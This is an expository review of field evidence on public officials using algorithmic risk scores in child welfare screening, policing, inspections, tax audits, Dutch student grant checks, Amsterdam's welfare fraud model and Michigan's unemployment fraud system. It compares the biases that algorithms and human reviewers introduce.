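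Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams effort in piecing together a family's past, which left them more attention for the new report. Suppose two families both score 17. One has a long file, but an investigator visited last month and found nothing new. In the other, a parent has just started drinking again. Visiting the second family is likely to do more good, although the scores are identical. The teams' notes provide some support for this explanation. When the score was available, the notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all of the fall in harm was in complicated cases, such as those in which the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

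The law did not allow a trial arm in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers simulated one that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. It would have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than staff did without the tool. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, it did no better at preventing harm than teams with the score, unless a single investigation had an implausibly large benefit. Grimon and Mills also considered investigating the highest-scoring children by default, as Allegheny does. Children who scored 20 but were not investigated had almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when staff lacked the tool, but only 0.1 more when staff had it, so a default would have prevented little additional harm.

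Other evaluations also test whether adding a score improves on officials' decisions alone, rather than whether officials improve on the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there responded to the score by placing more of the highest-risk children in foster care and giving them more services, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Good results therefore don't depend on ignoring the ranking, even though the two occurred together in Colorado.

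*Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) covers 121 counties in eight states. After counties adopted risk tools, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1%, mainly among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. That could mean fewer false findings against these families, or more missed maltreatment.

### What caseworkers say about a score

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a tool by the same developers. Randomly chosen teams could see the score, but were supposed to discuss the report before looking at it.

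Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but found the middle of the scale useless, because they had to either investigate or not. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". If an extreme score matched their view, they took it as confirmation and moved on, and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that agreed with the team. If it didn't match, they usually explained the difference away by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old history or alcohol, or didn't account for the current situation. Only two high scores changed a decision: a 16 in a case with unexplained cuts and a 20 in a case of alleged sexual abuse.

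Some of these objections were sound, since the tool did not take the new report into account. But caseworkers also often assumed, wrongly, that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, when this tool did not use criminal records. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so the transcripts cannot show how often the teams were right to dismiss a score. They do show that a team could dismiss a correct warning as easily as a false alarm. Because nobody questioned a score that matched their own view, a team with an unfair first impression of a family would have been unlikely to notice when the score was wrong in the same way.

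The researchers found no association between scores and decisions, but with so few cases they could have missed a moderate one. Caseworkers also knew that researchers were recording them.

### What made these workers effective

Extra information is the best-supported explanation. Hotline staff knew what the caller had said, could read the family's file and often knew which services were already involved. In the experiment by Sele and Chugunova, reviewers who had only the model's inputs made its predictions slightly worse. But it is not enough, because most of the bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues also had extra information and still did worse than the algorithm. The Colorado staff knew what the score left out, which may have helped them see where their own judgment was needed.

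The Douglas County teams also had more time, spending an average of 12 minutes on a report, while the bail hearings lasted less than five. In the trial, the benefits were concentrated in discussions of 15 minutes or more. Those discussions also covered the hardest cases, so this does not prove that the extra time caused the benefits.

Discussion may help because colleagues can challenge one another's prejudices or supply missing facts. Grimon and Mills found that equity improved more on some measures when teams were larger, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. The teams in the transcripts, however, mostly used discussion to defend the view they already held.

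The case for supervision is mixed. Allegheny's supervisors saw every report and often overrode the strongest recommendations, so review did not become a formality under the approval rule. But in the first version of the tool, the rule made it harder to leave a high-scoring family alone but no harder to investigate a low-scoring one. In the corrected data, 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children had the "mandatory" label, so a decision not to investigate was more likely to need approval if the family was Black.

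*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the Allegheny hotline, found no evidence that experienced workers were better at compensating for the faulty scores. But senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to recommend an investigation, even for cases with the same score and similar circumstances, so whether a family was investigated could depend on who handled the call. The study attributed the racial differences in decisions at the same score to the fault and to other features of the cases.

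## Field comparisons in patrols, inspections and traffic enforcement

Unlike hotline staff, who have to deal with every call, police patrols, health inspectors and tax auditors can check only a fraction of the streets, restaurants and firms they are responsible for, so much of their discretion lies in choosing where to look. Several field studies compare enforcement based on officials' choices with enforcement based on a formula.

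### Patrol maps in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, patrol officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department got a daily map of twenty target areas, each 500 feet square. On some days, chosen at random, an algorithm produced the map by forecasting burglaries and car thefts from the times and places of earlier reports. On the other days, a police crime analyst produced it. Officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. They were encouraged to patrol the target areas whenever they had spare time.

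Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on days when police used the algorithm and days when they did not. They scaled one division's figures because it had fewer algorithm days.

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests across the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41% | 41% |
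| Latino share | 45% | 46% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share | 49% | 56% |
| Latino share | 40% | 34% |

The racial make-up of arrests hardly changed across the divisions. Each side of the comparison had over 5,000 arrests, enough that a shift of three percentage points would probably have been detected. The evidence from inside the boxes is much weaker. The Black share of arrests there rose by 7 points, which is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 16 points.

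Arrests inside the boxes also roughly doubled. The algorithm's boxes had more than twice as much reported crime as the analysts', and arrests per crime were similar or lower, so Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to better forecasting. Because total arrests did not rise, the algorithm seems to have changed where police arrested people more than how many they arrested.

The finding of no difference does not show that either kind of map was fair. If officers arrest Black people for conduct they would overlook in white people, they would do so wherever a map sent them, and arrests would be equally skewed by race on both kinds of day. The trial had no days without a map and no independent measure of who had broken the law. It could show whether the algorithm added to the disparity under the analysts' maps, but not whether that disparity was justified. Brantingham and colleagues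 acknowledge this. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest, which account for far more of the contact between police and public than arrests do.

The result also depends on the data used by the algorithm. Brantingham and colleagues discuss a simulation by Lum and Isaac, who ran a similar algorithm on drug arrests from Oakland, California. Arrests in an area raised its predicted risk, which would send more police there and produce more arrests. Reports of burglary come mostly from victims, so patrols have less influence on them. Brantingham and colleagues warn against assuming that their result would hold for a system built on arrests or on offences that police choose whether to pursue.

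Two of the three authors had also worked on Mohler, Short and colleagues' *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), the original study of the trial's effect on crime. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several of that study's authors had a financial stake in PredPol, which sold the software. That is a reason to want a replication, although anyone can easily check the arithmetic on the arrest counts.

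### Speed cameras and police stops in Chicago

*The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compares speed cameras in Chicago, which leave no room for discretion about whom to ticket, with police officers, who choose which passing cars to stop.

It was hard to find out who was on the road, because many drivers on a neighbourhood's main roads live elsewhere. The researchers used mobile phone location data from about 46 million trips in the Chicago region and estimated drivers' race from the census figures for their home areas. In effect, a trip by someone from an area that is 80% Black counts as 0.8 of a Black driver's trip. The estimate will be wrong if, for example, Black and white residents of the same area use different roads.

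The main result, according to NBC Chicago, is that on a road where half of drivers are Black, Black drivers receive about 54% of camera tickets but make up about 70% of police stops. On a road where half of drivers are white, white drivers make up less than 20% of stops.

The contrast suggests that officers' choices add a large disparity. Sending more patrols to Black neighbourhoods would increase stops there, but could not by itself explain why the drivers stopped on a given road differ so much from the drivers using it. Other explanations are possible, since officers stop people for more than speeding and may patrol when the mix of drivers is different, but these differences would have to be large to explain the 16-point gap between cameras and officers. In *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police* (2024), Cornell University's account of the research, Xu suggests that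 cities consider banning stops for minor matters such as a broken taillight.

The researchers found that Black drivers were also more likely to get speed camera tickets, although their article for a general audience in the Chicago Defender was headlined *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets*. The researchers could not tell whether Black drivers sped more often on these roads or whether the estimate of who was driving was slightly off.

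Cameras can also be unfair because of where the city puts them. Suppose a city has two districts, one Black and one white, with equal traffic and equal speeding. It puts eight cameras in the Black district and two in the white one, and each camera catches 100 speeders. Black drivers get 800 tickets and white drivers get 200, even though every camera applies the same rule to every passing car. Comparing each camera's tickets with the drivers on its road would show no disparity. Xu and colleagues compared tickets with drivers on the roads that had cameras, so their result is little evidence of whether Chicago chose those roads fairly. Replacing officers with cameras shifts discretion from the officers to whoever decides where the cameras go.

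### Restaurant inspectors in Boston

Boston's health inspectors are supposed to visit every restaurant at least twice a year, but they completed only about 40% of these inspections. In early 2016 the city tried two algorithms for choosing which restaurants to visit first. The simpler one ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations. The other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review website Yelp. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019) described the pilot in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?*, and a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), gives fuller results.

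Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then combined their choices with the algorithms' in a randomly ordered list and asked inspectors to work through it. Inspectors knew the city had used data to add some restaurants, but not that an algorithm had picked them. The violation score in the table gives one point for a minor problem, such as a building defect, and up to five for a serious one, such as poor refrigeration.

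| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Average violation score when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 29% | About 11.7 |
| Yelp algorithm only | 108 | 27% | About 11.8 |

Inspectors were half as likely to visit a restaurant chosen by an algorithm as one they had chosen themselves, although the algorithms' choices had far more violations. Nearly every inspector favored their own choices. The reason they gave most often was distance, but an unvisited restaurant on an algorithm's list was often closer than the one they went to next. Inspectors also did not target significantly more overdue restaurants. They may have been following rules of thumb, since people involved in the pilot said inspectors considered older businesses, chains and seafood restaurants riskier. The restaurants inspectors chose had been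 open for 7 years on average, compared with 2 to 3 years for the algorithms' choices.

The size of the algorithms' advantage is uncertain because nobody knows what inspectors would have found at the restaurants they skipped. Of the restaurants the algorithms chose, inspectors may have visited the ones they already knew to be dirty. If the 28% or so that they visited averaged 12 points and the rest would have averaged 5, the algorithms' choices would have averaged about 7 overall, no better than the inspectors' own. Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors did not visit only the highest-ranked of the algorithms' choices. This makes the problem less likely, but inspectors could still have used information that was not reflected in the ranking.

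In the published version of the study, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) also conclude that the better predictions did not lead to better decisions. They add that inspectors departed from the recommendations partly to pursue the department's other aims, but that doing so did not improve the results.

The pilot measured how well each method found violations, but not fairness, which Glaeser and colleagues mention only as another aim a department might have. Both algorithms could pass on unfairness from past inspections, because the violations recorded depend partly on how strict the inspector was and on the time of day. The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants* describes research by Ibanez and Toffel, who found that inspectors cite about 3% fewer violations with each additional inspection in a day. A restaurant whose past inspections came first thing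 in the morning could therefore rank as riskier than an equally clean competitor.

Yelp data also reflect customers' prejudices. *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* (Ho and Altenburger, 2019) shows that using consumer data to target food inspections can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. In Boston, the Yelp algorithm found about as many violations as the simple one. The pilot was too small to rule out a sizeable difference, but it gave the city no clear reason to accept the extra risk of bias.

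### Tax audits and property values in Senegal

Until 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. The tax authority then let researchers use a risk score to select about half of the audit programme. The score added up points for discrepancies, such as declaring lower sales than customs records implied, and for anomalies, such as unusually low profits for the industry. Inspectors proposed their own cases first, without seeing the algorithm's choices.

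In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) report that the audits the algorithm selected were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those inspectors selected, and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The researchers estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised the amount detected only moderately. An earlier version of the paper put the shortfall at 89%, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

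Some of the shortfall may come from how inspectors treated the cases. An early draft, *How to target enforcement at scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), explains that cases the inspectors had not selected were labelled "New methods" in their spreadsheets. Inspectors could put less effort into these cases or never start the audits, which would reduce the evasion they found. But the researchers think the inspectors' expertise and the poor data explain the results. In the draft's preliminary figures, the algorithm was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with customs or other outside records, but less likely at firms without them. Only about 28% of taxpayers had such records.

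Audits that find more money can also treat firms less equally. Inspectors preferred large firms. Suppose they choose a firm that hides 10% of its 100 million francs in sales, while the algorithm selects one that hides 20% of its 40 million. Auditing the larger firm uncovers 10 million francs and auditing the smaller one uncovers 8 million, although the smaller firm hides twice the share of its sales. Focusing on large firms may be sensible for a tax authority short of staff, but it gives small firms a better chance of getting away with the same conduct.

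The trial registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), says that inspectors' private information could be valuable but that relying on it "opens the door to discrimination". The main results cover evasion, cost and corruption, but do not show whether inspectors unfairly targeted particular kinds of owner.

A separate experiment in Dakar, the capital, measured consistency and fairness directly, but in valuing property for tax rather than in investigations. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods between officials who used their own judgment and an algorithm that combined satellite images with details officials had recorded on site. They also tested a rule that used no information from officials. Certified assessors valued 2,289 of the properties as a benchmark.

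Differences between officials accounted for 34% of the variation in the size of the valuation errors. Officials also undervalued expensive properties so much that owners in the top fifth would pay 1.7% of their property's annual rental value in tax, compared with 3.8% in the bottom fifth. The law implied rates of 8.6% and 4.4%, respectively. The algorithm that used officials' records raised the rate for the top fifth to 5.2%, and the pure rule raised it to 6.6%. The pure rule did better because officials had entered some property details wrongly. Officials can therefore distort a result through the data they supply, even if they cannot override it.

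Corruption does not seem to explain the errors. Officials undervalued expensive properties just as much when they judged photographs in an experiment where they had nothing to gain. They also valued the same property 31% lower when told the owner was retired. But officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue the cheapest properties, especially if they had met the owner. To protect poorer owners, Knebelmann and colleagues suggest leaving the cheapest fifth of properties to officials and using the algorithm alone for the rest.

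The two Senegalese studies support opposite conclusions, probably for two reasons. First, the tax inspectors were highly skilled, while the officials valuing property knew little about prices. Second, the property algorithm was trained on almost 5,000 professional valuations, whereas the audit algorithm's designers had few records of which firms had evaded tax, so they had to choose the weights themselves.

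Discretion can also help when assigning cases to officials. In Peru's environmental enforcement, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that automatic assignment reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Assigning cases without regard to difficulty makes it easier to compare officials but may leave a difficult case with a novice.

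### Choosing cases and reviewing them

These studies mainly compare ways of selecting people, places or firms. They seldom observe an official deciding whether a particular recommendation is right, as a DWP employee does with a flagged request or a detective with a facial recognition match. The Chicago cameras made no recommendations to officers. In Los Angeles, officers logged when they entered and left the boxes, but the researchers knew only whom the officers arrested there, not whom they saw and left alone.

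The Boston restaurant inspections and the Senegalese audits come closest to detecting selective adherence, because researchers can see from the records which recommended cases officials took up. But officials may skip a case without rejecting the recommendation, and researchers would also need to know who owned each restaurant or firm.

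## Dutch audits that separate the score from the official's choice

Records from two Dutch systems can be used to tell how much of a disparity came from an algorithm and how much from officials. DUO, the national agency that pays student grants, recorded each student's risk score and which students its staff then chose to visit. The national statistics office later added the students' migration background. The city of Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' errors before it tried to replace their first screening of welfare applications with a model.

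### How DUO chose whom to visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, by about €200 a month for a vocational student in 2024. Some students claimed the larger grant while still living at home, so from 2012 to June 2023 DUO, the agency that pays the grants, used a fixed rule to score every recipient from 0 to 180. Younger students and those registered close to their parents got more points, and DUO then weighted the result by type of education. According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, the weight was 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels and 0.8 for university.

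*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the resulting categories. A score of 80 or more meant very high risk, 60 to 79 high, and 40 to 59 average. Suppose two students each get 60 points for age and address combined. The one in the lowest vocational levels ends up with 72 points, which is high risk, and the one at university ends up with 48, which is average.

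DUO did not penalise students on the basis of a high score alone. An employee worked through the list for each region in order of score, looked up more information and picked students for a home visit. Under written instructions, staff were to favour students who lived with relatives, at a crowded address or near their parents, and to pass over those who lived in student housing or care institutions, alone or as a couple. Staff also had some discretion. Contractors then visited unannounced and could question the neighbours if nobody was in. DUO decided on the basis of the contractors' report, and the student could file an objection with DUO and then go to court.

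### The disparity at each stage

*Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), which DUO commissioned from the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, follows about 249,000 students who received the grant in February 2014 and 50,000 who received it in February 2019. The table gives the share of each group with a non-European migration background, meaning that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

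| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients of the grant | 22% | 39% |
| Students the score put at high or very high risk | 36% | 38% |
| Students selected, if staff had picked at random within each risk band | 32% | 38% |
| Students visited | 63% | 69% |
| Students DUO found to be breaking the rules | 86% | 76% |

The third row is calculated from the audit's counts. It takes the number of students staff selected from each risk band (high, low and unknown) and assumes that background did not affect selection within a band. On that assumption, the score would have raised the non-European share from 22% to 32% in 2014, and the staff's choices raised it further, to 63%. In 2019 the score made almost no difference overall, and nearly all of the disparity among the students visited arose after scoring.

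The audit also found that in 2014, students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit. They were three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong (a false positive).

The score contributed to this, although it did not use origin. In 2014, 63% of recipients in the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at university. The share was 42% among students registered within a kilometre of their parents and 11% among those more than 50 kilometres away. Students with a non-European background also tended to be older, which lowered their scores, but not by enough to offset the effects of education level and distance.

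The overall result for 2019 was neutral, but it combined two groups with different results. Children of non-European migrants were still overrepresented among students rated high risk. Many students who had migrated themselves had parents whose address DUO did not know, so the rule put these students in the "unknown" category, from which staff rarely selected anyone.

### Students in the same risk band

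The most useful comparison is between students with similar scores. If staff had simply followed the score, students in the same band would have had about the same chance of a visit whatever their background. The last column shows the chance that staff selected a student with a non-European background, as a multiple of the chance for a student of Dutch origin.

| Risk band | Year | Students selected | Relative chance of selection |
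|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2014 | 2,400 | 5.5 |
| Low | 2014 | 640 | 1.8 |
| Unknown | 2014 | 140 | 2.3 |
| High | 2019 | 840 | 3.6 |
| Low | 2019 | 60 | 4.2 |
| Unknown | 2019 | 40 | 1.0 |

These counts exceed the number of students visited (about 3,180 versus 2,810 in 2014), probably because some planned visits never took place.

Even among students with low scores, those with a non-European background were more likely to get a visit. Some of the difference within a band could still come from the score, because the bands are broad and staff started at the top of the list. But the score cannot explain much of the difference in the high band in 2014. Students with a non-European background made up 36% of that band, 44% of its very-high-risk category and 74% of the students staff selected from it. Even if staff had selected only from the very-high-risk category, the score would have accounted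 for well under half of the increase from 36% to 74%.

The result for low scores in 2014 is much weaker. That band ran from average to very low risk, and 25% of the students selected from it had a non-European background. Students with that background made up 15% of the whole band, but perhaps close to 22% of the average category, where staff were most likely to look. The score could therefore explain most of the 1.8. In 2019, 60% of the students selected from the low band had a non-European background, compared with 25% of the band. That gap is too large to explain this way, but it concerns only 60 students. The high band is the best evidence that the staff's stage added a disparity.

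### Prejudice or instructions

Selective adherence would produce this pattern if officials took a high score more seriously when the student's name sounded foreign. But the written instructions could produce it too. Suppose two students score 70. One rents a room in a student house, and the other lives with an aunt a kilometre from her parents. An unprejudiced official who follows the instructions will visit only the second. If students from migrant families live with relatives more often, they will get more visits.

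Amnesty International gives reasons to expect such a connection. Living with relatives seems more common in some cultural groups, and students from ethnic minorities can find it harder to get a room in a shared house where the existing tenants choose the newcomer. The score already included distance from the parents, and the instructions counted it again. An earlier audit found that staff selected students registered within 2 kilometres of their parents more often than the students' scores would predict. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment made a similar mistake with previous arrests.

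Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials' prejudice caused the disparity, but it did not investigate how the disparity arose. To separate the possible explanations, a researcher would have to compare students with the same score and the same housing situation, and ideally check whether some employees selected more students with a non-European background than colleagues with similar lists. The statistics office provided only group totals, which do not allow these comparisons.

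Whatever the explanation, human review of the score did not protect these students. Hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have stopped an algorithm from widening a racial gap, but DUO's staff widened the gap already in the scores. If the instructions were the main cause, officials were largely applying a second set of rules, which the agency had tested no better than the first. Correcting only the score would have left most of the disparity in place, and training officials to recognise their prejudices might have done little to reduce what remained.

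### Whether the home visits found the truth

DUO's staff might defend their choices by pointing to the results. In 2014, about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background found that the student was breaking the rules, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019, the figures were about half and a third. If staff had been visiting students with a non-European background on weaker evidence, those visits would probably have found violations less often than visits to other students. By the false discovery rate, the process was harder on the other students, since most of their visits were unnecessary. But DUO visited so many more students with a non-European background that the process was harder on them by the false positive share.

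However, the findings are only as reliable as DUO's procedure, which allowed it to take away a grant without proving that the student had broken the rules. From December 2011 DUO did not have to prove that a student lived with a parent, only to make it plausible that the student did not live at the registered address. Amnesty International describes Mohammed, who had moved in with his uncle to help care for his grandmother. He was studying, doing a full-time internship and driving a taxi, and contractors visited four times during the day without finding him. Three neighbours told them they had never seen "a student" there. DUO reclaimed about €1,270 and fined him €635. He challenged both decisions. The court upheld the repayment because DUO had made its case plausible, but struck down the fine because a punishment required stronger proof.

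Another student, Maureen, lived with her grandmother. Contractors visited five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao, when most of her belongings were already in suitcases at her mother's house. DUO concluded that she did not live with her grandmother and reclaimed €3,500. At the time, DUO did not normally let students explain themselves before it decided. These few disputed cases show how a visit could lead to a finding against an honest student, though not how often DUO was wrong. Neighbours with a fixed idea of what a student looks like could also make such errors more common for some groups.

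Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings among students with a non-European background mainly to excessive checking. More visits lead to more findings, but that cannot fully explain the 2014 figures. These students received 63% of the visits but accounted for 86% of the findings. High scores may explain part of the difference, because they were more common among the visited students in this group. But even if every finding had come from the high band, at the same rate for all backgrounds, this group's share would have been about 74%.

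A memo to the education minister, Ministerie van OCW's *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), gives two possible explanations besides the extra checking. The contractors may have been biased, or these students may have broken the rules more often. DUO had never evaluated the contractors' practices, and the random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to show whether one group broke the rules more often.

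DUO's process found apparent violations at a much higher rate than random checks did. In those random samples, DUO found violations by 3.6% of students in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017. Among students selected through the full process, the rate was 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the score and how much from the staff. In the random checks it introduced in the summer of 2023, DUO withdrew only 0.54% of the grants involved. Students could by then provide evidence after a visit, which may explain part of the drop, but the mix of students also changed when the grant returned for higher education that September.

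### Objections and compensation

In 2014, 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background, and DUO upheld objections equally often for students of all origins. The objection procedure therefore left the ratio between the groups unchanged, as equal clearing rates for wrong flags would.

The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the algorithm had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background. The trade publication Computable reports that the authority found no objective justification for the criteria, and that DUO had never evaluated how the algorithm worked. The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024. In October a court annulled a decision against one student because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory risk profile. The following month the minister announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on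 the system since 2012 and refund the students. Holstege and colleagues put the cost at €61 million. The remedy covers both students who broke the rules and those who did not, so DUO does not have to reconstruct where each of them lived up to twelve years earlier.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Throughout the period DUO's records cover, staff had the score when they selected students, so the records cannot show whom the same officials would have selected without it. Amsterdam's records can show what officials would do without a score, at least for the first step of its welfare checks. A caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department, whose investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified,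 and after the national scandal over childcare benefits it also wanted to avoid discrimination.

Smart Check was a model designed to take over the caseworker's first screening. It used 15 features of an application, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution for each feature, so that staff can see what raised a score. Scores ran from 0 to 1, and any application above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

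Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It therefore learned to predict investigators' conclusions about people the city had already decided to investigate, and, like DWP's advances model, it could pick up any bias in those conclusions. The sample was also atypical. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgment.

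### The choice of fairness measure

The city's figures for the first model show why the choice of measure mattered.

| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but the false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that flags on them were more often wrong.

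Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because an unjustified investigation harms the person investigated, and the city wanted each group to carry the same share of that burden. It considered the false discovery rate too narrowly focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

The drawback of this choice is that equal false positive shares would not have given innocent applicants in the two groups equal risks of a wrong flag, because the groups differed in the proportion of applicants with nothing worth investigating. The figures imply that this proportion was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants in these data. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would still have had about a 34% chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

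### Caseworkers and three tests of the model

Amsterdam also checked its caseworkers for bias, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. The table shows which groups each screening method was more likely to flag wrongly, measured by the city's preferred standard.

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
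| Reweighted model, in the 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women |

The first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Lighthouse Reports judged the model more biased against vulnerable groups overall than the caseworkers. Replacing the caseworkers with this model would therefore have shifted errors from Dutch nationals and women towards foreigners and men.

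The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. Suppose investigators had found problems in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones. Suitable weights would make the rate in the training data 52.5% for both groups, so the model would be less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with problems.

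In tests on earlier applications, this almost eliminated the gap by nationality, and the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The city had corrected only for nationality, and full-time parents, whom the first model had already wrongly flagged more often than other people, fared even worse.

In the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more applications for investigation than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be justified. It may have flagged too many applicants because over half of the cases it was trained on were suspicious, a higher share than among ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off might have solved this.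 The reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

The higher rate for women may be partly due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would be 18.3%, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time if the model treated both sexes alike. A few months of data were probably enough to show that the earlier test had not guaranteed fairness, but not enough to establish a stable bias in the other direction.

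### Who decided that a flag was wrong

All these comparisons depend on a person's judgment of which applications deserved investigation. In the tests before the pilot, the city's experts re-examined flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. In the pilot, enforcement staff carried out real investigations. If the experts or staff were biased, the measured fairness of the model would be wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 Dutch and 100 non-Dutch applicants, and 40 in each group have done nothing wrong. If staff recognise all 40 innocent Dutch applicants but only 30 of the innocent non-Dutch ones, the records will show more wrong flags for Dutch applicants, and the model will look biased against them even though staff treated them better.

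Such a bias could help explain why both the caseworkers and the pilot seemed to wrongly flag Dutch applicants more often. It cannot be the whole explanation if the experts' standards stayed the same, because the first model showed the opposite pattern. One way to check would have been to compare several experts' judgments of the same files with nationality hidden.

Sources also disagree about what the pilot compared. The Pulitzer Center's account describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's Algorithm Register fits the second account, since it says the model chooses the label and an enforcement employee then checks it. If that account is right, the conclusion that the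 model did no better than caseworkers rests on a comparison with an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

People still reviewed flagged applications after the model replaced the first screening. According to the register entry, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a colleague then investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. Staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions and provided training to discourage automation bias. But the published comparisons cover flags, not final decisions about benefits, so they do not show whether these later reviewers corrected the model's errors equally well for each group, or whether one group ended up with more unjustified refusals.

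The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Paul de Koning, who managed it, told the reporters that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, though he would have liked about another year to improve it. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

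## Official inquiries into benefits decisions

Audits like those of DUO and Amsterdam count outcomes, but they seldom show what officials saw on their screens or why they acted on it. Official inquiries sometimes do, because investigators obtain internal instructions and question the people who wrote them. Inquiries are therefore good evidence about causes, but they are poor evidence about typical cases because they usually begin after something has gone badly wrong. For example, an inquiry into an office where staff approved thousands of bad flags cannot show how often staff elsewhere reject such flags.

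### Fraud findings with and without staff in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. According to Michigan Public (2015), MiDAS looked for claims in which the worker's information did not match the employer's, and could then issue a fraud finding without human intervention. The agency recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a worker accused of taking $1,000 too much faced a penalty of $4,000 plus interest.

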